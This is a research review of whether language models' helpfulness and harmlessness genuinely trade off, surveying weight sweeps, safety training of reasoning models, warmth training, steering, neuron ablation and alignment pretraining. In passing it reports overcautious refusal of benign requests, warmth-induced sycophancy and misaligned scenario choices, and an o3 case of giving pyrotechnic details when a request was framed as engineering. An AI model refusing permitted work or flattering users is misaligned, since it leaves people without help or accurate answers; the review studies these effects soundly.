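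The choice of models matters more. Without the Qwen models, the correlation is +0.91 under Qwen's scores but only +0.07 under GPT-5 mini's. The positive relation under GPT-5 mini therefore depends on one developer's models, and only seven others remain to check it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading so few models can be. It compares how well models recognised harmless agent records with how well the same models avoided completing harmful tasks. With seven models the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 it was +0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

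*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), another agent benchmark, also reports a negative correlation across models (−0.57) between completing tasks during an attack and resisting the attack. The scoring may be part of the reason, since an agent that safely refuses fails the task if there was no safe way to complete it.

### A limit of the training, not of the task

Other agents have done well on both scores, which is the best reason not to treat Plaut's negative correlation as a general law. GPT-5.1 scored 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety on Qwen's scale. The Phi 4 variant trained first for safety and then for helpfulness, with the higher β, was about as safe (2.52) but scored only 2.19 for helpfulness. A careful agent can earn full marks on both, so agents don't have to give up as much helpfulness on this task as Plaut's variants did.

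Even a change of instructions can make an agent safer with little loss of helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 models to stop if they could not rule out harm or needed more information. On ToolEmu, safety rose by an average of 0.40 points and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while its helpfulness stayed at about 1.04. The true loss of helpfulness may be larger, because their helpfulness evaluator did not use Plaut's safety-free wording. The evaluator's instructions allowed an agent to ask the user for help when necessary and told it to explain what it could not do.

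The sign reverses in this benchmark too. Before the new instructions, the models' safety and helpfulness scores had a correlation of +0.96, but the changes in those scores afterward had a correlation of −0.64. The average change is a better measure of the lost helpfulness than either correlation. Models that became much safer tended to lose more helpfulness, but five of the 12 improved on both scores.

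Even the variants that Plaut trained on both objectives at once fell on the same line as the others. Plaut warns that this may reflect a shortage of data. Few models in the collection were both safe and helpful, so the combined datasets had only 2,093 and 3,580 training pairs, compared with 10,151 to 13,380 for a single objective. Plaut went through the combined data three times instead of once, but this added no new examples.

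Plaut also tested only one benchmark and one training method, and trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A larger set gave nearly the same result, with an R² of 0.75. A broader study would have needed a lot of computing time, since this one already took about 400 days of GPU time.

None of the four source models was close to the state of the art, and newer agents may face a different trade-off or none that this method would reveal. On another benchmark, *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took an unsafe action in 4.0% of tasks and completed 66.3% of legitimate ones, before the researchers withheld any information from it. GPT-6-Luna was slightly safer, at 3.0%, but completed only 51.0% of the legitimate tasks. To find out whether either model faces a trade-off, researchers would have to change its balance between safety and helpfulness, as Plaut did with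 the four older models.

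## Other experiments that shift the balance in language models

Plaut shifted the balance between safety and helpfulness by changing the examples that a source model learned from. Other researchers have changed the weight on each objective, altered a model's internal activations, or switched off some of its components. The table matches these interventions with the biological experiments they most resemble.

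| What the researchers change | What they hold fixed | Nearest biological design |
|---|---|---|
| The weight on each objective in training | Source model, data and training method | Enlarging and reducing broods by several amounts |
| One trait, through examples of it | Source model | Changing brood size and measuring the parents' survival |
| The strength of a push on internal activations | The model's parameters | Giving a hormone at several doses |
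| Some neurons, switched off or overwritten | The rest of the model | Destroying follicles so that fewer eggs develop |

### One source model at several weights

In a weight sweep, researchers train the same source model several times and change only how much each objective counts. Tsoi and Dönmez did this for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the same multi-objective DPO loss as for their other pairs of objectives:

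−log σ([βd − (1 − w)m]/w).

Here d is the model's shift towards the more helpful response, m is how much more harmless that response is, and w is the weight on helpfulness.

Suppose people judging helpfulness alone prefer the more helpful response with log odds h. The average loss is then lowest when the quantity inside σ equals h, so βd = wh + (1 − w)m, a weighted average of the two preferences. If h is 2 and m is −3, a weight of 0.8 gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the model moves towards the more helpful response. A weight of 0.4 gives 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so it moves away.

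Tsoi and Dönmez trained Alpaca-7B, an early open-weight model, on 9,000 response pairs from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. Two existing evaluator models scored the results. The harmlessness scores below are one evaluator's "cost" scores with the sign reversed, so higher is better in both columns.

| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.24 | 2.37 |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | −2.53 |
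| 0.2 | 0.99 | −2.10 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | −5.54 |
| 0.4 | 2.42 | −5.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | −7.94 |
| 0.6 | 4.47 | −9.86 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | −10.58 |
| 0.8 | 5.80 | −11.76 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | −11.97 |
| 1 | 8.48 | −13.20 |

Across the eleven models, the two scores have a correlation of −0.95. All the models started from the same source, so differences in acquisition could not hide the trade-off.

Some steps go against the trend, however. The model with a weight of 0.2 beat the one with 0.1 on both scores, and likewise 0.6 beat 0.7 and 0.8 beat 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez trained one model per weight with a single random seed, so chance is a likely explanation. The overall trend is not in doubt, because these reversals are at most 1.2 points while the scores range over more than 10, but the sweep can't show the effect of a small change in weight.

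The experiment also doesn't locate the frontier. When Tsoi and Dönmez averaged the parameters of the models they had trained at weights of 0.2 and 0.4, the merged model scored 1.41 for helpfulness and −4.37 for harmlessness. It beat the model trained directly at 0.3 on both objectives, so that model must have been inside the frontier. Another weakness is that the evaluators were trained on a family of data that includes PKU-SafeRLHF. Tsoi and Dönmez also checked for repetitive text only in their other objective pairs, although this check greatly changed the results for UltraFeedback.

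### Safety training and the loss of reasoning

*Safety Tax* trained three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to respond safely to harmful requests. It used two sets of 1,000 examples: DirectRefusal, which pairs each request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, and SafeChain, which includes long reasoning. It then measured the models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, and the share of harmful requests they answered harmfully.

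| Model | Measure | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | GPQA accuracy | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek 32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek 32B | Harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO 32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% |
| LIMO 32B | Harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

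Every model lost accuracy after training on either set of examples. Because each model was compared with its own earlier score, differences between models can't explain the loss. But the comparison can't show that the models lost accuracy because they became safer. LIMO lost eight points of accuracy after SafeChain training, yet gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

The experiment had no control group of models trained equally long on harmless examples in the same format. DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly, and this alone could badly hurt its performance on difficult questions. After this training, s1.1 averaged 32.5% across three reasoning tests, below the 40.8% of the ordinary Qwen model its developers had started from.

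DeepSeek 32B lost only one point after SafeChain training. The researchers suggest that the examples suited it because a related DeepSeek model had written them. But its harmful answers also fell much less than those of s1.1.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that later studies have repeatedly found a conflict between safety and reasoning. It also lists attempts to reduce it, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe one of the most recent attempts in *SAVeR²*. They trained models on safety and reasoning problems together, and whenever the safety gradient pointed against the reasoning gradient, they removed the opposing part. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average on safety tests rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while its average on five tests of mathematics, coding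 and knowledge fell slightly, from 65.5 to 64.8.

Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but their results suggest that the tax is partly hidden. The added reasoning problems further train the ability that safety training might harm, much like extra food for parents with enlarged broods. Without those problems, safety training lowered the model's score on one coding test from 39.8% to 30.1%. The full method raised it only to 33.7%.

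Safety training also made the model refuse more benign requests. The source model refused an average of 4.7% of them across three tests. This rose to 47.7% after safety training, and to 22.3% after a version of the training that included benign requests. Someone who looked only at the average reasoning score would miss this and conclude that the model had become safer with almost no loss elsewhere.

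### Warmth and accuracy

The same design works for traits other than safety. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the responses in a warmer style without changing the content.

On four tests of factual and medical knowledge, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and to 11 points when they stated a false belief. Yet the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer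 who relied on those tests would probably have missed the loss of accuracy.

Unlike the *Safety Tax* experiment, this one had a control for the effects of training itself. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This control resembles the biologists' practice of swapping equal numbers of chicks between control nests, but a true sham treatment would have left the tone unchanged instead of making it colder. If a direct style improves accuracy, it could have hidden some damage from the training.

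In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added the missing control by also training models on the unrewritten responses. The table shows their average results across three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA).

| Source model | Change after training on original responses | Change after training on warm responses |
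|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Training on the original responses did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions, not from warmth.

That conclusion fits these training runs better than it fits the earlier study. Shi and colleagues used 15,870 conversations, almost ten times as many, so the training itself may have done more harm. Their test of whether models resist agreeing with the user also could not show a large loss, because the source models resisted in only about 4% to 6% of cases to begin with.

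A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests the opposite. They trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Training on warm versions of these examples left TruthfulQA scores almost unchanged, but scores on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. Training on versions with a tone suited to each kind of task changed the scores on that test by −8, +20 and −6 points. Warmth may therefore reduce honesty under pressure even when it does little harm to factual knowledge. However, the experiment had no version with an unchanged tone, so it compares only two styles of rewriting.

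Any such trade-off may also depend on the training method. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that generic warmth training made models less safe, but that one version of the paper's own method made them both warmer and safer.

### Pushing on internal activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. While the model runs, researchers add a vector to its internal activations, the numbers that represent the text it is processing. They find the vector by comparing activations for contrasting examples, such as harmful and harmless responses. They can multiply the vector by any strength r, which makes it easy to measure how the model's behaviour changes as r varies.

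Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived limits on what steering does. Let B be a behaviour score that runs from −1 (always misaligned) to +1 (always aligned), and let P be the probability that the model answers an unrelated question correctly. With B₀ and P₀ as the values before steering, the limits are

B ≥ tanh(ar + arctanh B₀) and P ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀)c(1 + b²r²/2)].

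a and b measure how strongly the vector affects behaviour and unrelated answers, and c, between 0 and 1, measures how tight the second limit is. The first limit assumes that the vector cleanly separates aligned from misaligned answers. The second limit, which holds only with high probability, assumes that the vector adds random noise to everything else.

In the abstract of a 2025 workshop version, Wolf and colleagues summarise this as alignment rising linearly with steering strength and helpfulness falling quadratically. Each description holds for only part of the range. The tanh curve is nearly straight in the middle but flattens near −1 and +1, so weak steering barely changes a badly misaligned model. The limit on helpfulness falls with the square of r only while r is small.

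The table shows the two limits for B₀ = −0.5, P₀ = 0.8, a = b = 0.5 and c = 1. The values of a and b are within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated.

| Steering strength, r | Behaviour score, at least | Chance of a correct answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.78 |
| 2 | +0.42 | 0.73 |
| 4 | +0.90 | 0.57 |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 2 improves behaviour by 0.92 and lowers accuracy by 0.07. Raising it from 2 to 4 improves behaviour by about half as much and lowers accuracy by more than twice as much, so moderate steering gives the better trade-off.

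In practice c was no more than 0.5, which makes the second limit much weaker. That limit then starts at 0.89, above the model's true accuracy of 0.80, and falls below 0.80 only once r exceeds about 2.8, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any loss for weaker steering. The evidence for an early loss comes from experiments on Llama 2 13B, where accuracy on exam questions was highest with almost no steering and fell roughly quadratically from there. A strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the behaviour scores from negative to positive, and Wolf and colleagues judged the loss of accuracy at that strength modest.

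This loss is probably not a trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. If it were, making a model less harmless should make it more helpful. But the second limit depends on r², so it is the same for steering towards worse behaviour, and when Wolf and colleagues steered a safety-trained Llama 2 in that direction, its accuracy fell too. The steering probably just disturbed the model. Wolf and colleagues attribute the loss to noise, and they say that ordinary training need not add such noise. They also measured helpfulness by correct answers to exam and coding questions, which is closer to general capability than to doing what a user asked.

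### Switching off neurons in reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the conflict inside their 54 small reward models, which were trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. In each model, they zeroed the activations of the 10% of neurons that were most active on the relevant data.

In the harmlessness-trained models, this reduced accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 12 points and slightly improved accuracy on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-trained models, accuracy fell by about 7 points on helpfulness tests and rose by about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons support the objective the model was trained for and often suppress the other.

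The individual tests suggest a simpler explanation for the gains.

| Reward model trained on | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 95.8% | 71.9% |
| Harmlessness | Prefer answering safe requests that look unsafe | 5.8% | 32.8% |
| Helpfulness | Prefer refusing dangerous requests | 0.2% | 14.1% |
| Helpfulness | Prefer answering safe requests that look unsafe | 91.4% | 70.1% |

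In each test, the model chooses between two responses, so guessing would give 50%. All four results moved towards 50%, as did nearly all the others of this kind. A harmlessness-trained model that almost always prefers a refusal will get nearly every safe request wrong. Anything that weakens its preferences will improve its accuracy on those requests, even if the neurons never suppressed helpfulness. Tanwar and Atanasova also report that the models' scores bunched closer to zero after the intervention, which fits this explanation.

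Their results for shared neurons are better evidence of a conflict. About half of the important neurons were the same for both objectives, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random. In the models trained on both kinds of data, switching off the shared neurons lowered harmlessness scores by 10.0 points and helpfulness scores by 4.4. Switching off the neurons that mattered for only one objective lowered scores by at most 1.2 points.

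Tanwar and Atanasova then copied activations into the shared neurons of these mixed models, first from a helpfulness-trained model and then from a harmlessness-trained one. They scored each test +1 if both copies changed the results in the same direction and −1 if they changed them in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. The two kinds of training had evidently given the same neurons different functions. On helpfulness tests the average was −0.04, compared with +0.09 for random neurons, which is little sign of a conflict.

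These were small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models handled both objectives at once much better. One possible reason is that a larger model has less need to use the same neurons for both.

### A large change at a small cost

Safety gains don't always come with a large loss. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) intervened much earlier, while models were still learning to predict text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when facing high-stakes decisions. The closest parallel in biology is a change in an animal's early environment.

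Tice and colleagues tested the models on scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose an aligned or a misaligned action. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on scenarios the documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on scenarios they didn't. The difference persisted after both models received the same post-training. When both were instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained without the added documents chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with them.

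The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%, mostly because of a few tests. Accuracy fell by 11 points each on easy science questions and everyday physical reasoning, but by only 2 on a broad test of knowledge. The ability to follow instructions did not change.

Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, and it is small next to the drop in misaligned choices. It may not be a tax on alignment, though. They point out that the developers of the original training data had tuned it to do well on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered the scores. Adding the same amount of neutral synthetic text instead would have tested this. Each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, too many for them to repeat runs with different random seeds, so they don't know how much the scores vary by chance.

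Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents at the very end of pretraining, using about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. The capability average fell by two points instead of four. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout pretraining.

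## Telling a real trade-off from a false one

Differences in capability can hide a real trade-off, but correlations can also suggest a false one. Helpfulness and harmlessness can be negatively correlated even when a developer could improve one without harming the other. The cause may be the choice of models or prompts, the way evaluators score responses, faults in the training data, or a weak training method, and each needs a different check.

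### Which models reach the comparison

Suppose a developer builds nine models, one for each combination of helpfulness and harmlessness scores from 1 to 3. The two scores are uncorrelated across the nine models. The developer then releases only the models whose two scores add up to at least 4.

| | Harmlessness 1 | Harmlessness 2 | Harmlessness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 1 | Withheld | Withheld | Released |
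| Helpfulness 2 | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Helpfulness 3 | Released | Released | Released |

Among the six released models, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is −0.5. Of the three models with a helpfulness score of 1, the developer released only the one with the top harmlessness score.

Stricter selection has a larger effect. Suppose the two scores follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances and a correlation of r. Selecting on their sum leaves a fraction k of the sum's variance and does not change the variance of their difference. The correlation among the selected models is then

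[k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)].

If the developer releases the best half of the models, k is about 0.36. For the best tenth it is about 0.17.

| Correlation among all models | Among the best half | Among the best tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.47 | −0.71 |
| +0.5 | +0.04 | −0.33 |

So two scores that rise together across all models can appear to trade off among the best ones.

A good way to check whether a trade-off is real is to train variants of one source model, using objective weights chosen in advance, and report every run. Adding the rejected models to see whether the negative correlation fades is a weaker check, because including weak models also makes capability more variable, which could hide a real trade-off.

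### Which prompts reach the test

Choosing prompts can have a similar effect. In *Conformal Arbitrage*, Overman and Bayati (2025) describe a system that picks the response a helpful model prefers, unless that model has no clear favourite, in which case a more cautious "guardian" chooses. They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has about 90,000 prompts with two responses each. They kept only the 3,552 prompts where the responses differed in harmfulness and the more helpful one was not the safer one.

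On these prompts, every switch from one response to the other raises one score and lowers the other, so a plot of helpfulness against harmlessness must show a trade-off whichever models the system uses. Choosing such prompts makes sense for testing a system that handles conflicts, and Overman and Bayati describe them as essentially the hardest cases. But the plot doesn't show how often helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, or whether a third response could have been both helpful and safe.

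To tell a real trade-off from a false one, an investigator would need to let the models write their own responses to a random sample of user requests, then report the results separately for harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests.

### How evaluators score refusals

A refusal can count for harmlessness and against helpfulness by definition. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) graded OpenAI models' responses as safe or unsafe and scored their helpfulness from 1 to 4. A flat refusal gets a 1, even if the model could not safely have said anything more useful. A refusal that adds safety advice gets a 2. So on malicious requests, part of any trade-off comes from the decision to call a refusal unhelpful.

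They also averaged helpfulness only over safe responses, so that harmful answers would not earn credit for being useful. This is sensible, but it can create a false trade-off when safety training changes which responses count. Suppose a model answers 100 prompts in full, and 60 of the answers are safe. Its average helpfulness over the safe answers is 4. After safety training, it still answers those 60 prompts in full but refuses the other 40. All 100 responses are now safe, and their average helpfulness is

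(60 × 4 + 40 × 1) / 100 = 2.8.

Safety has risen and helpfulness has fallen, although no user has lost a safe answer. Comparing scores on the same 60 prompts before and after training would show that this is not a real trade-off.

### Faults in the training data

Many studies of helpfulness and harmlessness rely on the Helpful and Harmless dataset that Bai and colleagues released in 2022. In its harmlessness half, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, and training favours the other. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues read 4,200 of the conversations that the dataset treats as harmless.

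Only 11.8% of the responses were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each conversation themselves, and only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but labelling errors could not explain a problem this large.

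They then used DPO to train three older models on the helpful part of the dataset, on all of it, or on a version without prompts that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpful part | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | All | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Without identity terms | 23.2% | 49.2% |
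| Pythia 2.8B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Without identity terms | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpful part | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | All | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Without identity terms | 21.4% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data made every model refuse more unsafe prompts and more safe ones. Many of the extra refusals prevented no harm, even though the overall pattern looks like a clear trade-off. After training on the whole dataset, GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, compared with 20% of those that mentioned older people. The scoring may have added to the effect. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so a model that apologised for not understanding could count as having refused.

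Chehbouni and colleagues argue that other researchers have mistaken such faults for an inevitable trade-off. They surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the dataset. Half mentioned a trade-off or "alignment tax", treating it as a consequence of making models safe instead of a result of oversimplified objectives or poor data. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that some conflict is real, for example when a user asks how to kill someone.

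The experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues does not show how much of the trade-off would disappear with better data. When trained on data without the identity terms, GPT-2 Large refused fewer safe prompts but also fewer unsafe ones, while Pythia refused slightly more safe prompts and slightly fewer unsafe ones. Chehbouni and colleagues say they did not intend the filtered version as an improved dataset. A direct test would replace only the faulty responses and labels, and keep the prompts, the number of pairs and the training method the same. Tanwar and Atanasova trained their reward models on the same dataset, so the conflict they found in shared neurons may also partly reflect its faults.

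### Weak training methods

A model can also seem to face a trade-off because its training never led it to a better response. Yuan and colleagues give an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained to either comply or refuse. The model gave full technical details for setting off pyrotechnic material when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

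An alternative, safe-completion training, multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a full but dangerous answer might earn 0 × 1 = 0, a flat refusal 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, and general advice without the dangerous details 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Training then favors the general advice over both the dangerous answer and the refusal.

OpenAI compared two models that differed only in whether they had refusal training or safe-completion training. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% for the other model. They also found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The refusal-trained model was therefore inside the frontier, meaning that safety and helpfulness could both be improved at once. Some conflict between the two may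 remain, because automated graders scored the safe-completion model slightly lower on safety for malicious requests about illegal activity.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* improves the way training combines two objectives. The usual method multiplies each objective's gradient by its weight and adds the results. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−0.6, 0.8), with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted sum is (0.68, 0.16), and a small step along this sum improves the first objective but worsens the second. A small step in the direction (0.5, 0.5) would improve both. With two objectives, such a direction always exists unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

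The paper's method, RACO, searches near the weighted sum for the direction that most improves whichever objective would otherwise improve least. It limits this correction so that an objective with a low weight can't dominate. In one experiment, models learned to write summaries that were both good and short. People had preferred the longer summary in 60% of the 92,858 examples, so the objectives often conflicted directly. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two older methods all raised Llama 3.1 8B's quality score, but only RACO also raised its conciseness score.

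The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less one-sided. At high weights on harmlessness, RACO's models were slightly less harmless than those from the older methods, though much more helpful. When GPT-5.1 was told to put harmlessness first in comparing responses, RACO beat both older methods on all four models at a helpfulness weight of 0.8. At a weight of 0.2, it won only 43% of the comparisons with one of the older methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. As the weights changed, RACO's models still gained on one objective and lost on the other.

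### The case for an intrinsic conflict

Better data and methods may not remove every conflict. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, offers a theory of which conflicts should last. It treats safety and a capability as two directions in the space of a model's internal activations, with an angle α between them. Training can shift the activations by a distance of at most B, because developers penalise large departures from the source model. If C is the change in capability, the largest possible gain in safety is

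S = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

Young measures the conflict by a "tax rate", which for one capability is cos² α.

| Angle | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Change in capability at the largest safety gain | Tax rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +B | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87B | +0.5B | 0.25 |
| 90° | B | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87B | −0.5B | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −B | 1 |

The table shows that the unavoidable trade-off is at an angle of 180°, not at 0°, where Young places it. At 0°, the equation reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate is the same whether the two directions help or oppose each other. Anyone who uses this theory to look for a trade-off needs to report the cosine's sign along with the tax rate.

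Young applies the same equation to helpfulness and harmlessness. If training must leave a capability unchanged, the formula for a partial correlation gives the cosine of the angle between the two objectives' remaining directions of improvement, with overlaps between directions replacing correlations between scores. At 120°, training can still improve both objectives, each by half as much as it could gain alone. Every gain in one requires a loss in the other only when the angle is 180°.

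The theory also predicts how the tax changes with model size. A model has to represent many features in a limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features overlap by accident. If m unrelated capabilities point in random directions, they add about m/d to the tax rate of a model with d dimensions. For 100 capabilities, that is 0.1 at 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 at 10,000. Other overlaps come from the data and remain at any size. Young suggests that writing persuasively and writing manipulatively rely on the same skills, such as anticipating a reader's objections, so scaling would not separate them.

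Young proposes measuring the tax on each task in models of increasing width. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap between safety and capability was accidental, and if it levels off, the overlap is intrinsic. Young predicts that the tax will fall for arithmetic and translation but level off for persuasive writing and chemistry. The paper reports no experiments. Its theory assumes that training makes only small changes and that linear directions represent safety and capability well.

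Tanwar and Atanasova's results give a rough idea of what such a test might find. In the SmolLM2 family, reward models trained on both kinds of data were less accurate than the average of those trained on one kind, by 6.0 percentage points at 135 million parameters, 4.0 at 360 million and 1.0 at 1.7 billion. The shrinking gap looks like an accidental overlap. In the GPT-2 family, however, the gap fell from 4.8 to 3.5 points, then rose to 5.9 in the largest model, whose results also varied much more between training runs.

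Even a clear levelling-off would not prove that a conflict is intrinsic. In Young's theory, the lasting part of the tax depends on the data, so faulty labels could keep it high at every size. An intrinsic conflict should also persist after the labels are corrected and the training methods improved. A simpler test for individual requests is to ask skilled people to write a response that independent evaluators rate highly for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If they succeed, the request does not force a trade-off, but if they repeatedly fail, it probably does, at least under those definitions.

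### One complete test

Tanwar and Atanasova trained six models on each of three kinds of data, with three runs per combination. This is part of the design a complete test needs, but they did not vary the weight on each objective in steps or include a control for the effects of training itself.

A fuller version could take three sizes of one model family, all trained on the same data, and train each at five weights, some favouring helpfulness more than the source model does and others favouring harmlessness more. The steps between weights should be small, since extreme changes can cause losses that realistic ones would not, as in the brood experiments. At each size, a sixth group would receive sham training that keeps the prompts, number of steps and response lengths the same but uses pairs in which neither response is more helpful or more harmless. With three runs for each combination, this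 takes 3 × 6 × 3 = 54 runs, the same number as Tanwar and Atanasova's.

Each run needs its own random seed, a number that determines chance elements such as the order of the training examples. Assigning seeds to combinations at random before training starts prevents an investigator from giving the luckiest seeds to a favoured weight. The repeated runs then show how much the scores vary by chance. Such estimates are rare. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

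The evaluators should not have supplied the training labels, and each should judge one objective without instructions about the other. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that language-model judges add uncertainty unless researchers check them against people or task results. Human raters should therefore score a sample too. The investigator should also check for changes in length and repetition, and choose tests on which the source models score well below the maximum.

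The next table shows invented average scores for two sizes and three of the weights.

| Training | Small model, helpfulness | Small model, harmlessness | Large model, helpfulness | Large model, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 62 | 72 | 82 |
| Sham | 47 | 57 | 69 | 79 |
| Helpfulness weight 0.2 | 40 | 70 | 62 | 82 |
| Helpfulness weight 0.5 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Helpfulness weight 0.8 | 60 | 50 | 78 | 78 |

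Across the six variants with a weight, helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of +0.42, although they trade off within each model size. When the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the small model loses one point of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness it gains, while the large model loses only a quarter of a point. At a weight of 0.2, the small model is 12 points less helpful than its source model, but sham training also produces 5 points of that loss.

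Real results could follow several other patterns.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| At every size, raising the weight on either objective improves it and lowers the other | A real trade-off for these models, data and training method |
| The same, but the cost per point gained shrinks as models grow | Much of the trade-off comes from limited model capacity |
| The scores trade off within each size, but larger models do better on both | Differences in capability would mask the trade-off in pooled data |
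| Some variants beat the sham group on both scores, but the variants still trade off against one another | The source model was inside the frontier, and the objectives compete closer to it |
| The sham group loses as much as the other groups | Training itself does the damage |
| The trade-off appears with the training evaluator but not with independent ones | A scoring artefact |
| Pushing in either direction lowers the same score | General disruption, as with strong steering |
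| The weight changes one score and leaves the other unchanged | No trade-off within the range tested, provided that the second score could have changed |

The design still could not separate an intrinsic conflict from faulty data or a weak training method, because all 54 runs use the same data and method. The investigator could test three more conditions, only on the largest model, where limited capacity matters least: corrected labels, a better method such as RACO, and both together. With five weights and three seeds per condition, that means 45 more runs. If the trade-off shrinks with corrected labels or the better method, the data or the original method caused part of it. If it stays the same in all three conditions, the case for an intrinsic conflict becomes much stronger, though an even better method might still reduce the trade-off.
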